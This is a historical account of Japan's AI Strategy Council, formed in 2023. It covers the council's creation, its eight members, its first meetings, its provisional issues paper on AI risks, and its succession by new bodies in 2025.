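Newspapers reported the plan for a council before Kishida announced it. While the G7 ministers were still meeting in Takasaki, Nikkei Asia reported from there that Japan would set up an AI strategy council in May to look into policies for its ministries. On 2 May the Yomiuri Shimbun reported that the members would include experts, but that their focus was unclear. The government had therefore decided on a council by 30 April at the latest, within three weeks of Altman's visit, apparently before settling what it would do. Neither newspaper names the person who made the decision.

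Murai's team met again on Monday 8 May, this time for an hour. The communications ministry reported on the Takasaki meeting, and the education ministry explained how it would approach the use of AI in schools. The Digital Agency presented the agreement on officials' use of ChatGPT, which was still a draft two weeks after the first meeting. According to the Cabinet Office's *第2回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), the officials also discussed AI's risks and reported on their efforts to find out how AI services handled data. The agenda was much broader than on 24 April, and close to the range of subjects that the council would take up three days later.

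The following day Kishida invited six AI specialists in their thirties and forties to the Prime Minister's Office. Jiji Press calls them young business leaders, but at least one was an academic, Naoaki Okazaki of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, whose laboratory recorded the visit in *Round-Table Meeting with the Prime Minister* (2023). Takahiro Anno, a 32-year-old AI expert, surprised Kishida by speaking to him in Kishida's own voice. He used a device that imitated the prime minister's tone and pitch, with software that had needed only two hours of training, Sim reports. The demonstration made the danger of deepfakes plain to Kishida shortly before he was to discuss them with other heads of government, and he mentioned them as a risk at the council's first meeting.

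The guests gave more measured advice. Daisuke Okanohara, who runs an AI company, wanted Japan to understand the risks better and learn more about how to use AI safely. Fumiko Kudo, who headed an organisation affiliated with the World Economic Forum, asked for international rules that would help people use AI in practice. Kishida replied that the government would deal with the problems while watching both AI's potential and its risks, and that much depended on whether it could keep up with the field. He then announced a "strategic conference" of experts and officials from the relevant ministries.

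None of these four guests joined the council. Its eight members met at 9:30 a.m. on 11 May, less than 37 hours after Jiji reported the announcement, so the government had almost certainly picked them before the announcement. JST reports that Kishida told the meeting that the AI Strategy Team came under the new council, although the team had already existed for 17 days and met twice.

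## The council's mandate, members and first work

The AI Strategy Council was formally the "AI Strategy" expert panel for strengthening and promoting innovation policy. It advised the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, which was made up of all cabinet ministers. It had no statutory basis and no power over ministries, so its influence depended on access to those ministers and on a timetable that led directly to the government's June policy documents.

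### An advisory panel

The ministers created this type of panel by a decision in July 2018, which they amended in April 2021. Under its seven clauses, the Chief Cabinet Secretary decides which subjects need a panel, chooses the members and names the chair. A panel helps coordinate innovation policy across ministries and studies specialist matters related to the Integrated Innovation Strategy. It normally meets in private, and its chair decides how much of the discussion to publish. No clause gives a panel a budget or authority to instruct a ministry.

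The ministers' council had no statute of its own either. It was based on a prime minister's decision of April 2021, so the government could reorganize the whole structure without going to parliament.

The AI Strategy Council had the same formal name as Yuichiro Anzai's earlier panel, the AI Strategy Implementation Council. That name appears in the earlier panel's minutes from September 2021 and in a July 2024 Cabinet Office document about Matsuo's council, and only the everyday name in brackets differs. On paper, the government seems to have kept the panel and replaced most of its members. Under the 2018 decision, this required only the approval of Hirokazu Matsuno, the Chief Cabinet Secretary, although Kishida announced the council. *Atsushi Okada becomes a member of the AI Strategy Council, Cabinet Office* (2023), published by Okada's law firm, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, dates his appointment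 to 11 May, the day of the first meeting.

In practice the change was larger. At that September 2021 meeting, Anzai's three members had approved a single item by passing papers around. The new council had eight members, met with ministers present and had the AI Strategy Team, which had already met twice, to follow up its discussions. Hideki Murai, rather than the experts, ran the Team, and the council's list of members also names him as moderator of the council's first meeting.

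### The eight members

Four of the members were university researchers, three ran companies and one was a lawyer.

| Member | Post in May 2023 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Matsuo (chair) | Professor of engineering, University of Tokyo | Deep learning |
| Arisa Ema | Associate professor, University of Tokyo | AI ethics and governance |
| Atsushi Okada | Lawyer, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto | Technology law |
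| Yoshihiro Kawahara | Professor of engineering, University of Tokyo | Networked devices |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Chief executive, Sony Research | AI and robotics |
| Yohei Sadoshima | President, Cork | Manga and fiction |
| Kunihiro Tanaka | President, Sakura Internet | Cloud computing |
| Shinichi Yamaguchi | Associate professor, International University of Japan | False information online |

Only Kitano stayed on from Anzai's panel. Three of the eight (Kitano, Matsuo and Okada) had contributed to the LDP's White Paper. Sadoshima, whose company represents authors, was the closest the council had to a representative of creators. No member came from a trade union, a school or a consumer group. In 2024 the council planned to fill one of those gaps by including a researcher from an association of consumer advisers on its proposed list for a study group on AI legislation.

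Matsuo had been an outside director of SoftBank Group, the technology investor, since 2019, a tie relevant to the council's work. His slides for a later lecture list the directorship just above his post as chair. The day before the council first met, SoftBank's telecoms company said it was considering a Japanese GPT, and in July it announced plans to spend about 20 billion yen on AI chips. Tanaka's company sells computing capacity, which the council was about to ask the government to support. None of this shows that either man slanted his advice, and a government that wants to know about data centres will struggle to find experts with no stake in them. But the 2018 decision has no clause on members' outside interests, so members and officials had to handle any conflicts themselves.

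### Forty minutes on 11 May

The first meeting lasted from 9:30 to 10:10. That time included Murai's presentation of the government's issues paper and Kishida's closing remarks, so each of the eight members can have spoken for only a few minutes. Ministers submitted their remarks in writing. The Cabinet Office's minutes do not name the member who made each remark, but a few can be identified from what they said.

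On regulation, one member called the choice between hard law and no hard law unproductive. This member argued that a sensible law could help companies by making their obligations predictable, if it dealt with serious human rights violations, national security and interference in democracy. Those are the White Paper's three risk areas, so the speaker was probably Okada. The same member complained that Japanese law defines things in such detail that it falls behind technology, and expected more regulation by broad principle, with companies judging risks for themselves. Another member preferred soft law wherever possible and wanted to start from existing work in international standards bodies. A third had just attended a World Economic Forum meeting on generative AI, where some participants wanted approval before release, as for medicines. The minutes don't record any member asking for such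 approval in Japan or ruling out legislation altogether.

The case for a Japanese model was partly about regulation. One member accepted that companies could build good services on foreign models in the short term, but wanted Japan to build at least one model on the scale of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Researchers believed that new abilities emerged at about that size, and the member wanted Japan to be able to study why. If a country had only observed other people's models from outside, its safety standards might also hold back its own industry. This is a reasonable argument for having people who know how to train large models, but a weaker one for a particular size. Another member pointed out at the same meeting that researchers were now trying to match the largest models with smaller ones trained on better data, and that open models were advancing fast.

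A third argument for building at home was economic. One speaker, almost certainly Tanaka, since he mentioned taking a company public 18 years earlier, put Japan's trade deficit in information services at 4.7 trillion yen. He expected cloud services alone to produce a deficit of nearly 10 trillion yen by 2030. He argued that if Japan only used foreign digital products, it would become poorer the more it digitised. The size of the deficit was less certain than he made it sound. At the second meeting, a member put the deficit in IT services at about 3 trillion yen and expected about 8 trillion in 2030, while the council's own paper gave the current figure as 4 trillion. The definitions may differ, but neither the minutes nor the paper explains how. The argument also leaves out what Japanese companies gain from the services they buy.

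A member warned that AI had given everyone the means to spread false information through influence campaigns, for example by combining text generators with automated social media accounts. The proposed remedy was a service where anyone could upload a picture and learn how likely it was that AI had made it. The proposal depends on detection keeping up with generation, which is not discussed in the minutes. A member from the creative sector could not yet tell whether AI would help Japanese artists or let foreign ones overtake them.

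Several members wanted more flexible research support than the annual budget cycle allowed. They disagreed about how far behind Japan was. One regretted that Japanese research had fallen behind, and another that Japan was barely visible at the international meetings where people heard the latest news. Sanae Takaichi, the science minister, wrote that Japanese research was by no means weak, even on foundation models, and that other countries had pulled ahead by quickly deciding to invest heavily.

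Kishida ended by telling the officials on the AI Strategy Team to examine a wide range of fields quickly, to make the most of AI's potential and deal with its risks. The council would go on discussing the results, and he wanted its conclusions reflected in the Integrated Innovation Strategy, in international rules and in the Basic Policy, the government's annual statement of economic and fiscal policy. Jiji Press noted that the Basic Policy was due in June, which gave the council a few weeks.

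### The provisional issues paper

The council produced its paper in 15 days. The members write in its introduction that they compiled it after intensive discussions with the AI Strategy Team. Murai presented the draft at the second meeting, on 26 May, which lasted an hour. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the members then met without the ministers from 18:20 to 20:20, revised the wording and agreed the final text. Kitano, who had missed the main meeting, joined the other seven for this session.

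The experts therefore had the final say over the draft, but officials probably wrote part of it. Some passages report progress within the government, such as ministries having asked public agencies to follow their approach to generative AI. Others must have come from members. The introduction praises the city of Mitoyo for working with a university laboratory to build a chatbot that explains the city's rubbish-sorting rules. Matsuo's lecture slides describe the same project and include a diagram of how it works, which suggests that the unnamed laboratory was his.

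The introduction is also the most weakly argued part. The council contended that Japan was well suited to generative AI, citing its shrinking workforce, its fondness for friendly robots such as Doraemon and Astro Boy, and an opinion that Japanese people would be good at devising prompts. A labour shortage does create demand for automation, but a fondness for cartoon robots is little evidence that a country can train a competitive model.

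Most of the paper concerns risk. The council named seven risks and proposed a response to each.

| Risk | Main recommendation |
|---|---|
| Leaks and misuse of personal information | Developers should disclose how they handle data, and the government should check the services it uses |
| Easier and cleverer crime | Enforce existing criminal law and study how to stop models giving harmful answers |
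| False information that destabilises society | Enforce existing law and develop tools to detect AI-made content |
| More sophisticated cyberattacks | Collect and publicise examples, and use AI for defence |
| Cheating and weaker creativity in schools | Issue guidelines before the summer and teach pupils about AI |
| Copyright infringement | Explain current law, then have experts clarify the difficult cases |
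| Unemployment | Gather research on jobs and consider retraining |

Throughout the paper, developers and users are to assess their own risks first, the authorities then apply existing law, and the government considers new measures only if that law proves inadequate. For the transparency of AI systems in general, the council suggested revising the government's guidelines and looking at outside certification and audits. The LDP's White Paper had asked the government to examine legislation in its three risk areas, while the council kept legislation as an option to consider after the other steps.

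That order had support at the second meeting. One member argued that strong regulation would block legitimate uses while driving harmful ones out of sight. Another doubted that a duty to label AI-made content would work, because it might push unlabelled content underground. The paper left out proposals that went further. A member who thought current copyright law broadly sound had suggested at least discussing a way to pay rights holders, and another had raised possible special measures during elections and disasters. A third, by contrast, worried that Japanese companies, anxious not to offend artists, might hold back while foreign companies trained on Japanese work and took the market.

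On using AI, the council called for better links between public and private data, a review of the national standards for digital skills, and support for start-ups. It wanted ministries to set an example by using AI themselves, and several were already testing it on public information.

The recommendations on development were more forceful. The council judged that Japan's supply of computing power fell far short of demand and urged the government to expand it as fast as possible. It also warned that electricity would be the next obstacle and suggested using data centres outside the big cities. It recommended that public bodies open their data to Japanese companies and researchers, and that national research institutes assemble more Japanese-language data. Otherwise, it said, the government should leave development largely to the private sector to avoid becoming a bottleneck, but developers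 who took public money should accept greater responsibility for transparency.

The paper omits the 175-billion-parameter target and includes no budget. According to Matsuo's later slides, a Japanese project had begun building a model of that size on the state-run ABCI computing facility. The paper does not establish that the council's advice led to the project.

The council answered the White Paper's call for a command post in one sentence. It noted the argument for a stronger command post and replied that ministries should make policy together around the council itself and the AI Strategy Team. This confirmed the arrangement Kishida had just set up and gave no one new powers.

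### From the paper to government policy

The paper moved quickly because the people who had to act on it had helped to prepare it. At the start of the second meeting, Takaichi promised to include its contents in the government's policy documents. The officials took it up again three days later, on 29 May. According to the minutes of the AI戦略チーム (2023), the Cabinet Office reported on the council's meeting, and the officials discussed next steps, the school guidelines and the route from AI research to industry.

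On 8 June, four weeks after the AI Strategy Council's first meeting, the ministers' council approved the paper together with the draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023. The ministers did not meet but approved the documents by circulation, as Anzai's panel had done in 2021. Members of the AI Strategy Council had asked the government to hear from the public and from businesses when it turned the paper into policy, but the schedule left little time for that. The cabinet adopted the strategy on 9 June and the Basic Policy a week later.

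It is harder to tell how much the experts changed. The promises on generative AI that Digital Watch found in the draft strategy matched the council's advice. But the Cabinet Office compiled the strategy and was also the council's secretariat, so the two texts would have been similar even if the members had contributed little. In supporting domestic development, the experts also backed a decision that the ministry had largely made, since the industry minister had announced the expansion of ABCI on 11 May, before the council had recommended anything.

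### The succession in 2025

Parliament passed Japan's AI law on 28 May 2025. The government had based the bill on an interim report by the council and its study group. At the council's 14th meeting, on 2 June, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba announced that the government would set up an AI Strategy Headquarters and a new expert panel by the autumn, according to AI戦略会議's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The headquarters, led by the prime minister, first met on 12 September. Unlike the 2023 council, it had a basis in legislation, and the ministers' council's revised founding document lists it among the government's command posts. The new expert panel met a week later and elected Matsuo as its chair, whereas under the 2018 decision the Chief Cabinet Secretary would have chosen the chair. The panel's 16 members included all eight founders of the AI Strategy Council. They were to advise on a basic plan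 for AI, which the government intended to adopt by the end of 2025 and review at least once a year. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's AI policy office gave priority to AI for particular industries and to "physical AI", which controls machines such as robots.
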